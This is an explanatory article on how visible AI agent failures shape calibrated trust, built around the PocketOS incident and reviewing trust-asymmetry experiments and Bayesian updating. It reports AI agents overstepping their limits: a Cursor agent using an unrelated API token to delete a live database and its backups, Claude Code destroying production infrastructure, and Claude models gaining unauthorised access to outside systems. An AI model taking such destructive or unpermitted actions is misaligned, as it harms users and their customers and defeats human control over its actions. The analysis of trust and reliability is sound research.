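# How a single visible agent failure shapes trust in AI

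## What is calibrated trust, and what counts as a visible agent failure?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions for its user, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Users have to decide how much work to give an agent and how closely to check the results. They seldom know how reliable the agent is, so they judge it by what they have seen it do, what its makers promise, and failures reported in the news. Researchers in psychology, economics and human–computer interaction study how such failures change people's trust, and whether the change moves it closer to or further from the system's real reliability.

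### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in a post on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

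The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the software where developers test changes before customers see them, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for an API token (a string of characters that lets a program give commands to an outside service), found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held the live data. Railway required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups, which were stored in the same volume.

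Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, agrees on the main points. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and Railway's API carried out the deletion at once with no way to undo it, although the company's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same action. The two accounts differ on the token, which PocketOS had created to manage web domains. Crane complained that Railway gave every token full permissions. Abdelwahab replied that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but conceded that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

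Crane found out first and within ten minutes had told Railway's chief executive publicly on X. The rental firms found out on Saturday morning, when customers were at the counter and the firms had no record of who they were. Everyone else learned of it from Crane's post, which had more than 6.8 million views by the time Leib (2026) covered it for ABC News on 29 April in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Two days earlier, Crane had announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway kept a second set of backups off site, and the deletion had only made them look unavailable. Crane wrote the original post believing that three months of bookings were gone, and many of its readers may never have seen the correction.

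Some coverage also named the wrong company behind Cursor. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib called it Railway's product. Anysphere made Cursor, as Dina (2026) confirms in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*. SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere that August, according to Moon (2026) in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. A reader of Mallett's article would hold Anthropic responsible for safeguards that Anysphere had built.

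It matters who was responsible for what, because the failure put several relationships at risk. Anthropic was the developer, the company that builds the model. Anysphere deployed that model inside Cursor, and PocketOS deployed Cursor on its own systems. Crane was therefore both a user who had trusted Cursor, Claude and Railway and a supplier whom the rental firms had trusted. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, assigns these roles slightly differently. Its entry *Incident 1469* lists Anysphere and Anthropic as developers, PocketOS as the deployer, and PocketOS and its customers as the harmed parties. Crane blamed the vendors, while Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reported that the internet largely blamed Crane.

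### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on something that could harm you if it fails. *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, defines trust in a machine as the attitude that it will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as following a system's advice, delegating a task to it or paying for it. Trustworthiness is a property of the thing trusted. *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments (Irlenbusch, 2026), gives ability, benevolence and integrity as examples of its components, a list that goes back to research on trust between people. For an agent, ability matters most, and in practice it means reliability, or how often the agent does the job without doing damage. Benevolence and integrity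 apply more naturally to the companies behind the agent, for instance to whether they tell customers what went wrong.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is at the task in hand. Overtrust is more trust than that reliability warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See called distrust, is less. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had already named the corresponding behaviours in *Humans and Automation* in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped.

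An agent that succeeds in 95% of tasks fails about 50 times in a thousand. A user who acts as if the success rate were 99% is prepared for about 10 failures, and one who acts as if it were 70% is prepared for about 300.

Overtrust and undertrust both cost money. Suppose a failure does $100 of damage, and a $3 review beforehand would prevent it. Without review, the agent does 5% × $100 = $5 of damage per task on average, so the review pays for itself. The overtrusting user expects only 1% × $100 = $1 of damage, skips the review, and loses $2 per task on average. Now suppose review is impossible and doing the task by hand costs $20. The undertrusting user expects 30% × $100 = $30 of damage from the agent, does the work by hand, and wastes $15 per task on average.

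More generally, if a failure means a loss of L and avoiding the risk means a loss of c, depending on the agent is worthwhile only when its success rate is above 1 − c/L. That threshold is 97% in the review case and 80% in the by-hand case. Miscalibrated trust does harm when it changes a decision. A user who estimates the agent's success rate at 90% is also wrong, but loses nothing because they make the same choice in both cases as someone who knows the true figure.

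The same formula shows why a single success rate is too coarse a guide. If a failure would cost $100,000, a $3 check is worth making unless the agent succeeds more than 99.997% of the time. A developer can sensibly let an agent edit code unsupervised but deny it permission to delete a database. Lee and See call this specificity, the degree to which a person's trust is tied to particular functions of a system and particular moments rather than to the system as a whole.

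Crane's error seems to have been of this kind. PocketOS had paid for the most capable model available and had written safety rules into its project, and Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails against destructive commands. "I thought we were protected," Crane told ABC News, as Leib reports. But the rules were text that the model was supposed to follow, and nothing outside the model enforced them. Crane may have had a fair idea of how often the agent made mistakes, but he overestimated how well he was protected from them.

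*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata, 2026) describes a similar accident two months earlier that had a different aftermath. alexeyondata had let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run Terraform, a program that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure. The agent destroyed an online school's live platform, including two and a half years of student submissions, and Amazon's support staff took 24 hours to restore the database. He blamed his own over-reliance and kept using Claude Code, but he now reviews every Terraform plan and runs every destructive command himself. He reduced his reliance only on the function that had failed. Crane told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day.

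Neither reaction alone shows whether a person's trust is calibrated. Irlenbusch makes the general point that we can't infer calibration from use alone, because it depends on whether the use fits the evidence about the system. Refusal isn't conclusive either, since a person may turn down an accurate system because they believe a human should make the decision. Irlenbusch cautions against treating that as irrational aversion.

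### Four ways to measure trust

Since trust is an attitude, experimenters have to get at it indirectly, and four methods are common.

- **Ratings.** Participants say how far they agree with statements such as "I can depend on this system", often on a scale from 1 to 7.
- **Bets.** Participants stake money on whether the system's next answer will be right. The odds they accept indicate the success rate they believe in.
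- **Willingness to pay.** Participants name the most they would pay to use the system. In a standard design a computer then draws a random price, and they buy at that price only if it is no higher than the figure they named, which removes any reason to shade the figure.
- **Following advice.** Participants make an estimate, see the system's estimate, and revise. If someone starts at 40, sees 60 and settles on 55, they have moved 15 of the 20 points, a "weight of advice" of 0.75. Other versions let participants hand over the whole decision.

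These measures can disagree even when everybody answers honestly, because each one is affected by something besides trust. Suppose a radiologist believes that an AI reads 80% of scans correctly and that she reads 90% correctly. She rates the AI well and would bet on it, but she goes with her own reading whenever the two conflict. A trainee who puts the AI at 60% and himself at 50% rates it poorly but follows it every time. Advice-taking measures trust in the system relative to trust in oneself. Bets also depend on how much a person dislikes risk, and willingness to pay depends on what the task is worth and what else is available. Ratings have no consequences for the person giving them, so they may not match what that person would do with money or safety at stake.

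Some of the evidence for these distortions comes from privacy research, where economists have long inferred attitudes from behaviour. Irlenbusch reports a 2023 experiment by Ackfeld and Güth in which strategic incentives and comparison with peers made people more willing to share personal data, so their willingness to share is a poor measure of whether they trusted whoever collected it. Irlenbusch also covers work by Tomaino and colleagues in which people demanded more for their data when paid in money than when paid in goods. Neither study tested AI agents, but there is no obvious reason why a price for an agent's services should measure attitudes more reliably than a price for personal data.

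Bets have a clear advantage over ratings for judging calibration because they yield a probability, which an experimenter can compare with the system's actual success rate. A rating of 5 out of 7 can't be called too high or too low for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, because the two numbers are in different units. Ratings can show that trust fell after a failure, or that it fell by more than a success had raised it (trust asymmetry), but they can't show whether the fall was warranted.

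### How an agent's failure differs from a wrong answer

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only after somebody acts on it, and that person has a chance to notice the mistake first. An agent can act on a bad guess before anyone has read it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a report on PocketOS, explains that agents can search files, use login keys and call outside services.

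Some of these events cannot be undone, but that depends on more than the agent. If the PocketOS deletion had gone through Railway's dashboard, Crane would have had 48 hours to reverse it. Railway has since extended that delay to its API, so the same mistake by the same model would now do much less damage. Users depend on the reliability of the whole system, including its permissions and backups, and that can improve without any change to the model.

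Users are often not watching, and agents can act too fast for a user to intervene. Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds of the PocketOS incident. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a later case, from September 2026, in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Even users who are watching can approve a harmful action. The owner of the online school saw the agent announce that it would run Terraform's "destroy" command, thought this sounded logical, and let it go ahead. He had missed an earlier step, in which the agent loaded an old file that listed the live platform among the things Terraform controlled.

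Errors also build on each other. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. Even without this effect, a ten-step job in which each step has an independent 95% chance of success will succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A user who has seen the agent get single steps right and expects the same reliability from the whole job will overtrust it.

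An agent's later account of what happened is weak evidence. Crane asked Cursor why it had deleted the volume and presented its reply, a list of the rules it had broken, as a confession. Live Science points out that such a system generates text from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation. The list may well be accurate, but it does not show that the agent understood its mistake or would avoid it next time.

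An agent failure here means that an agent does something its user did not ask for or permit, or does a requested task badly, and this causes harm or would have if nobody had intervened. The failure becomes visible when users or the public learn of it through their own experience, a company's disclosure or the news. This can happen long after the failure itself. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, and TechTarget reports that one had gone undetected for months. During those months, that incident could not affect anybody's trust, although it was as relevant to the model's reliability as it was when Anthropic announced it.

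The public therefore sees a skewed sample that overrepresents sudden, dramatic failures whose victims have an audience. Public records share this bias because they draw on news reports, and they can also repeat early accounts that leave out later developments. The machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an automated incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" among the consequences, while the AI Incident Database's entry mentions that Railway helped to recover the data. Neither entry includes the number of tasks Cursor completed that week without such a failure, which a prospective customer would need to estimate how often it fails.

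## Do people lose trust in AI faster than they gain it?

In most experiments that compare the effects of failures and successes, a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. The size of the difference varies widely between experiments, and in some, trust recovered after a short run of successes. The claim predates its application to AI, and some of the early evidence for it came from surveys about nuclear power.

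### From nuclear power to automatic pumps

*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) is the usual source for the asymmetry principle, the idea that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In Slovic's research on nuclear energy, people said that negative events would affect their trust far more than positive ones. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. But in two surveys about the nuclear industry and the food supply, reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), the effect of news depended on people's existing trust in the industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad. Established trust may therefore survive some bad news.

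These surveys are weak evidence about AI. They record how people think an event affects their trust in an industry, which may differ from how their trust changes when a machine they are using fails. Good and bad news are also hard to match in size. A leak at a reactor is a larger event than a clean inspection, so a person could react more strongly to the leak without giving bad news extra weight.

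Experiments with machines avoid some of this, because the researcher decides when the machine fails and can ask about trust each time. In an early experiment in 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray had participants operate a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each trial. A pump malfunctioned on trials 26 and 40. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

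Lee and Moray then fitted a model in which trust on each trial depends on trust on the trial before, on the plant's output and on whether a fault occurred. In simplified form:

trust now = a × previous trust + b × output − c × fault

Here "fault" is 1 if a fault occurred and 0 otherwise. The constant a determines how long a failure keeps affecting trust. Suppose a is 0.8 (an invented figure) and a fault takes 2 points off trust. One trial later trust is still down by 1.6 points, and four trials later by about 0.8. In a model like this, the damage fades through normal operation, without apology or repair. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation that used a similar simulated plant, found that the effects of faults were spread over several trials.

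Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, proposed that two feedback loops govern trust in an automated aid that diagnoses faults. Each correct diagnosis raises trust a little, and people check the aid less as they trust it more. If nothing goes wrong, they check even less, until a failure starts a loop in the opposite direction. To test this, the researchers had participants supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system with such an aid. Participants saw 20 correct diagnoses and one or two wrong ones, and rated their trust five times. Trust fell sharply after the wrong diagnoses, and failures had stronger effects than good experience. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports the same conclusion, but it adds little independent support because the same three researchers used the same kind of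 task.

A failure can lower trust only if the user notices it, and many users don't. In another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 42 engineering students worked with some version of the aid, and 18 followed its first wrong diagnosis. Eleven of the 18 had opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. They had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, and the researchers suspect that some of them looked at the readings without taking them in. Of 14 other students who had no aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

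The pasteurization plant and space capsule studies don't show how much trust a typical failure removes compared with how much a typical success adds. Both systems failed only once or twice after a long run of good performance, so surprise may have made people react more strongly, whether or not that was justified. Five ratings spread over more than 20 diagnoses also can't isolate the effect of one success.

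### Forty trials with a rating after each

Yang and colleagues designed their experiment to measure every rise and fall in trust, with failures common enough to be unsurprising. Seventy-five adults each looked at 150 pictures for two seconds per picture. After a four-minute distraction, they saw 40 pairs of pictures and had to say which picture in each pair they had seen before. For each pair, they chose from memory, saw an algorithm's suggestion of "left" or "right", made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then marked their trust in the algorithm on a sliding scale, which the researchers converted to 0–100. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it made mistakes but not how often.

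The change in trust from one trial to the next depended on what the person and the algorithm had each got right:

| Person's first choice | Algorithm's advice | Person's final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |

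(Two more combinations are possible, in which people reject advice that agrees with their own first choice. Almost nobody did that.)

The fairest comparison keeps the person's own answers the same and changes only the advice. When the person was wrong both times, good advice raised trust by 1.6 points and bad advice lowered it by 4.2, or about 2.6 to 1. When the person was right both times, good advice raised it by 1.2 and bad advice lowered it by 3.7, or about 3.1 to 1. So in this task it took about three good recommendations to make up for a bad one. The asymmetry held even though the least reliable version of the algorithm failed 12 times in 40, so the rarity of failures can't fully explain the earlier results.

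Average losses of trust were fairly small, ranging from 3.7 to 5.0 points out of 100. Individual losses varied a lot, with standard deviations of 4.2 to 4.6 points.

In the table, trust fell by 5.0 points when bad advice led a person to abandon a correct answer, and by 3.7 when the person kept the correct answer despite it. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, since the advice was equally bad in both cases. But participants chose whether to follow the advice, which weakens the evidence for a bias. Those who changed their answer may have been less sure of it, or may have trusted the algorithm more to begin with and so had more trust to lose. For good advice, the outcome made no significant difference (1.9 points against 1.6).

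Yang and colleagues also found a contrast effect, in which people judged the algorithm against their own performance. Good advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a person's wrong answer, but by only 1.2 when it confirmed a right one. Bad advice lowered trust somewhat more when the person's own answer had been right (5.0 points against 4.2), but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

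The size of the steps did not differ significantly between the 70%, 80% and 90% reliability groups. Yang and colleagues conclude that people trust a less reliable system less simply because it fails more often. Final trust did rise with reliability, from 57 points to 74 to 82. But moving from 70% to 90% reliability turns eight failures into successes, and each change should add nearly 6 points if the steps are equal. The 90% group should therefore have finished about 45 points above the 70% group if both started level, but the gap was only 25 points. The steps probably did vary with reliability, by amounts too small to detect with groups of about 25 people.

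### How many errors does it take?

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people lost money when they bet wrongly on a simulated question-answering system, which makes it a useful addition to studies based on ratings. The questions were fictional, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. For each of 60 questions, participants saw the system's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement.

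The system was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence was informative, ranging from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. One group saw the system answer 10 questions normally, then get five wrong while stating 70–100% confidence, then answer 45 more normally. A control group saw only normal answers.

The group that saw the confident errors bet about 5 cents on average, while the control group bet about 7 cents. Some of that gap could come from differences between the people in each group. When Dhuliawala and colleagues compared each person's bets before and after the errors, they estimated a drop of 1.4 cents. The errors also made people worse at the game. People who saw them judged the system's answers correctly 78% of the time, against 89% for the control group, and afterwards earned about 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2.

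Participants could bet on the system being wrong, so a high bet shows confidence in telling its right answers from its wrong ones, not necessarily trust in the system. Ordinary errors did no visible harm, since the control group's bets rose even though the system got roughly 18 of 60 questions (30%) wrong. Errors that the system presented as near-certain lowered bets. Correct answers given with low confidence also lowered them, but by less.

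Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Participants | Change in bet after the errors (cents) | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, questions 41–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 27 | −0.5 (not significant) | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 39 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 30 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 30 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 30 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

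The second row shows neither that one error destroys trust nor that it is harmless. The estimated drop after a single error was half a cent, with a p-value of 0.24, so a drop of that size could easily be chance. With only 27 people, the experiment was too small to settle the question. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 1.3 cents to a rise of about 0.3 cents, which includes both no effect and an effect nearly as large as that of five errors. If the half-cent estimate is right, the first error caused a larger drop than the average of the first five (0.28 cents each).

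Bets fell further as the number of errors rose to five. The drop was somewhat smaller after seven or nine errors, but with 30 people per group, the differences between these three drops may mean little.

Trust recovered slowly, and this is hard to defend as good calibration. By the last 20 questions, people who had seen five errors had relearned to judge the system's answers almost as well as the control group, correctly 90% of the time compared with 92%. Yet they still bet less, 5.3 cents compared with 6.8. Since a bet won or lost the same amount, anyone who expects to be right more than half the time earns most on average by betting the full 10 cents. Both groups were too cautious by that standard, and the errors had made the group that saw them more so.

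Confident errors in one subject also made participants more cautious about another. In another version of the game, the system answered both trivia and mathematics questions but made its confident errors in only one of them. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other, so participants did distinguish between the two.

### One bad recommendation from a financial adviser

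Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, tested a single failure with a much larger sample of 294 South Korean adults who had invested in funds. They received three rounds of hypothetical investment advice and rated their trust on a 7-point scale in each round. The first round went well for everyone. In the second, two thirds learned that the recommended fund had lost money. About half of that group then read an explanation of causes such as a decline in biotech shares and the risk of concentrated investments.

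The error lowered trust by about 0.95 points compared with people whose advice stayed accurate, a drop Han and Ko call a "single-error shock". It accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust across rounds that other factors left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.141). People who scored higher on a financial literacy test lost more trust after the error and recovered more strongly, though the effect of literacy was small.

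The drop in trust lasted one round. By the third round, the average trust rating among people who had read an explanation had risen from 4.50 at the start to 4.75. Among people who had seen the error but read no explanation, it had risen from 4.55 to 4.73, and among those who never saw an error, from 4.60 to 4.88.

Han and Ko nonetheless report that explanations repaired trust, because people who received one recovered more between the second and third rounds. But both groups started and finished at almost the same average level of trust, so the group that recovered more must have been lower in the second round. Its members had not yet read the explanation at that point, so they had presumably lost more trust by chance. The experiment gives little reason to think that the explanation changed where trust ended up.

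Half of the participants received advice from an AI "robo-advisor" and half received identical advice from human experts. Participants' responses to the error did not differ significantly between the two groups. Han and Ko had expected people to punish the AI more. Many researchers have thought the same, on the theory that people expect machines to be flawless and so take a machine's error as proof that it is broken. This expectation is known as the perfect automation schema. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that other recent research has also contradicted the theory. A sample of this size could miss a modest difference, but the result suggests that some of what people call distrust of AI is the ordinary reaction to bad advice from anyone.

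Nobody in this experiment lost real money, and it lasted only 20 minutes. However, *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found a similar recovery in automated driving. Malfunctions lowered trust temporarily, and it recovered as the car drove on without errors. Trust did not fall even temporarily when people had received fuller information about the system beforehand.

### Why no single ratio fits

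No one has established a general ratio between the rates at which people lose and gain trust in AI. Figures such as "3 to 10 times" faster for losing trust circulate, but they are not based on measurements. Yang and colleagues measured ratios of 2.6 and 3.1, but only for young adults recognising pictures with the help of an algorithm.

The advice experiment by Han and Ko shows that the weight of a failure relative to a success can depend on whether the success comes before or after the failure. Two rounds of good advice raised trust by 0.28 points in the group that saw no error, or 0.14 per round. Among the other participants, trust fell by roughly 0.8 points after the error, so by this comparison a failure counts about six times as much as a success. But the first round after the error raised trust by about a full point, which makes a failure count for less than a success. Both calculations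 use the same people and the same scale.

Trust may appear to fall faster than it rises partly because rating scales have a maximum. Someone at 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points but can lose 90, so some asymmetry will appear even if the person gives successes and failures equal weight. After a failure, the rating has more room to rise. Yang's participants finished with average ratings of 57 to 82, so most of them probably had room to move in both directions, but the maximum could still have limited the gains of those who trusted the algorithm most.

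Trust can rise overall even when a failure lowers it much more than a success raises it. Suppose a success raises trust by g, a failure lowers it by r × g, and the system succeeds with probability p. The average change per task is then g × [p − r(1 − p)], which is positive whenever p is greater than r/(1 + r). With Yang's ratios, the break-even success rate is between 72% and 76%. With a ratio of 10, it is 91%. An agent that succeeds in 95% of its tasks would gain trust on average unless each failure lowered trust at least 19 times as much as a success raised it. Real trust eventually levels off, so the formula gives only the direction of change, but it explains why an unforgiving user can still come to overtrust the system.

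Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, found that people both gained and lost trust in an AI as they learned how its predictions turned out. They asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at speed-dating events would want a second date, then let them revise each prediction after seeing an AI's. They measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's prediction. Some participants also learned the true outcome each time, so they saw the AI's mistakes as well as its successes. On balance, these participants trusted the AI more than those who never learned the outcomes. But when they had followed the AI and it was further off than their own first guess, they trusted it less on later predictions and often moved in the opposite direction from its advice.

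All of these participants also saw the successes. People who know an agent only from the news see almost none, so p is close to zero for them whatever the agent's real success rate. Their trust would fall after each report even if they weighted successes and failures equally.

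## How much should one failure change a reasonable person's trust?

An unbiased person will often lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success, so the asymmetry in Yang's experiment and others doesn't prove that people overreact. To judge whether they do, we need to know how much their trust should have changed. We can work this out with Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in light of new evidence.

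### Counting successes and failures

Suppose a user wants to know how often an agent succeeds and learns only by watching it work. Statisticians usually describe this kind of uncertainty with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. They behave like running counts of successes and failures. The user's best estimate of the success rate is m = α/(α + β), and the total n = α + β is the weight of evidence behind it. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β, so the estimate changes as follows:

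after a success, m rises by (1 − m)/(n + 1)

after a failure, m falls by m/(n + 1)

A failure therefore moves the estimate m/(1 − m) times as far as a success does, which is 19 times as far for a user who expects the agent to succeed 95% of the time. The failure has more effect because the user already expected a success.

A user who starts with no idea how good the agent is (α = 1, β = 1) and then sees 18 successes in a row reaches Beta(19, 1), an estimated success rate of 95%. A second user has the same estimate from a much longer record, Beta(1900, 100).

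| Estimate before | Weight of evidence | After one success | After one failure | Successes needed to undo the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 1 |
| 95% | 20 | 95.2% | 90.5% | 19 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 95.002% | 94.95% | 19 |

The more evidence a user already has, the less one failure lowers their estimate. It lowers the first user's estimate by 4.5 percentage points and the second's by about 0.05. But both users need 19 successes to get back to 95%, because that number depends only on m.

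This asymmetry matters because someone who lost as much trust after a failure as they gained after a success would, over time, drift towards complete trust in any agent that succeeded more than half the time. With the Bayesian ratio, the user's estimate moves, on average, towards the agent's real success rate.

By this standard, participants in the picture-recognition experiment look fairly sensible. A Bayesian who had correctly estimated the algorithm's reliability at 70%, 80% or 90% would react to a failure 2.3, 4 or 9 times as strongly as to a success. Yang and colleagues measured ratios of 2.6 and 3.1 across the three groups together, which are, if anything, low. The comparison is rough because trust ratings are not estimates of a success rate.

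The formula also implies that, for a given weight of evidence, people with more trust should lose more of it after a failure. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) reports this pattern among people who watched a robot clear a table. The higher their trust, the more they lost when the robot failed and the less they gained when it succeeded. But a rating scale with a maximum would produce much the same pattern, so this is only weak support for the Bayesian account.

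A better test is whether the asymmetry changes with the evidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people guess, 50 times each, whether an AI's answer was right, given only its stated confidence. The AI was right half the time in every group, but it overstated its confidence in one group and understated it in another. People learned to correct for both, and their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. Li and Steyvers then fitted a model that allowed people to learn at different speeds from right and wrong answers. Wrong answers had more influence when the AI was overconfident, and right answers had more when it was underconfident. A fixed tendency to dwell on failures can't explain that reversal. However, when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants never properly learned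 the pattern.

### What is at stake

How far an estimate should fall is a separate question from whether to keep using the agent. If a success is worth b to the user, a failure costs L and not using the agent is worth nothing, the earlier threshold for the success rate r becomes

r > L/(b + L)

because the average gain, r × b, must exceed the average loss, (1 − r) × L.

Two people can see the same failure, revise their estimates by the same amount and reasonably do opposite things if failures cost them different amounts. If b is $1 and a failure costs $15, the threshold is 93.75%, so the user whose estimate fell from 95% to 90.5% was right to rely on the agent before the failure but should stop now. If a failure costs $9, the threshold is 90% and the same user should keep relying on the agent.

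This calculation leaves out that a user who quits stops learning about the agent. Twelve more successes would take the estimate back above 93.75%, but a user who has quit will never see them. Hertwig and Erev (2009) discuss this as the hot-stove effect in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, a review of research on how people choose between gambles. The name comes from Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on any stove again, and so never learns that some are cold.

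Undertrust lasts longer than overtrust because a user who has given up on a good agent gets no new evidence to correct the estimate. A user who trusts an agent too much will eventually see it fail and trust it less, perhaps after a large loss. The obvious remedy for undertrust is to keep using the agent where L is small, such as on a copy of the data or with a person approving each risky step. The owner of the online school did something close to this when he kept using Claude Code but ran the destructive commands himself.

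### When a failure may reveal a defect

So far, we have assumed that the user doesn't know the agent's success rate, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. Sometimes a user worries more specifically that, although most agents are sound, this one may be among the few with a serious flaw that can't be seen from the outside.

Suppose 5% of agents are defective and fail on 5% of tasks, while sound agents fail on only 0.1%. Before any failure, the odds that a given agent is defective are 1 to 19. A defective agent is 50 times as likely to fail on a given task, so one failure multiplies those odds by 50. They become 50 to 19, a probability of about 72%. The user should now expect the agent to fail on about 3.7% of tasks, up from 0.35%. A second failure would raise the probability of a defect to 99%.

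Successes undo this slowly. A defective agent succeeds 95% of the time and a sound one 99.9%, so each success multiplies the odds of a defect by only 0.95/0.999, or about 0.951. It takes 78 successes in a row to bring the probability of a defect back to 5%.

In this example, the user knows exactly how reliable agents are on average but should still react strongly to one failure, because the failure is evidence that this agent isn't typical. With Beta(1900, 100), one failure had little effect on trust because the long record was the agent's own.

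How much trust should change depends on the factor of 50, which varies with the kind of failure. If the agent failed because the instructions were ambiguous, and a sound agent would have failed just as often, the factor is 1 and the user has learned nothing about whether the agent is defective. Finding out why an agent failed can therefore be more informative than watching it do many more tasks. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, Crane and Abdelwahab identified the flaw in Railway's setup in their accounts, so nobody had to estimate the odds that there was one.

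### What changes with agents and news reports

Copies of an AI model have the same flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting errors, cites a 2021 argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that when many institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them. A failure in someone else's copy is therefore evidence about the reader's own, provided that both people use the model for similar work and with similar permissions. But ten failures caused by one flaw are not ten independent pieces of evidence that the model is bad in other ways. Some errors also recur across different models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models from different providers chose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

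"Perfectly correlated" is too strong for agents, because the same agent can behave differently when it repeats a task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that succeeds once may fail when it runs the same task again, and argues that only repeated runs can measure reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls the tendency to succeed or fail consistently on one task "outcome consistency" and treats it as a separate component of reliability. Users can test for this in a way they rarely can with human workers, by restoring the starting conditions in a safe copy of the system and running the failed task 20 times. If the agent fails every time, it can't do that task. If it fails once, the original failure was partly bad luck, but one failure in 20 is still too many when the failure destroys a database.

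Updates to an agent make old evidence about it less relevant. Suppose the user with the long record, Beta(1900, 100), gets a new version and decides that the old record deserves only 1% of its former weight. The estimate is still 95%, but the distribution is now Beta(19, 1), so the next failure should lower the estimate by 4.5 percentage points instead of 0.05. Reasonable people should therefore react more strongly to failures just after an update, even if they expect the new version to be no worse. Old failures should also count for less once a company has changed the system that failed, as Railway did.

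News reports raise a different problem, because they give the number of failures without the number of runs. To get a failure rate from them, a reader would have to calculate

failure rate = reported failures / (runs × share of failures that get reported)

Ten reported disasters in a year would mean a rate of 1 in 10 million if there were 100 million runs and every disaster was reported, but 1 in 1,000 if there were 1 million runs and only one disaster in a hundred was reported. These rates differ by a factor of 10,000, and readers usually know neither the number of runs nor the share of disasters reported.

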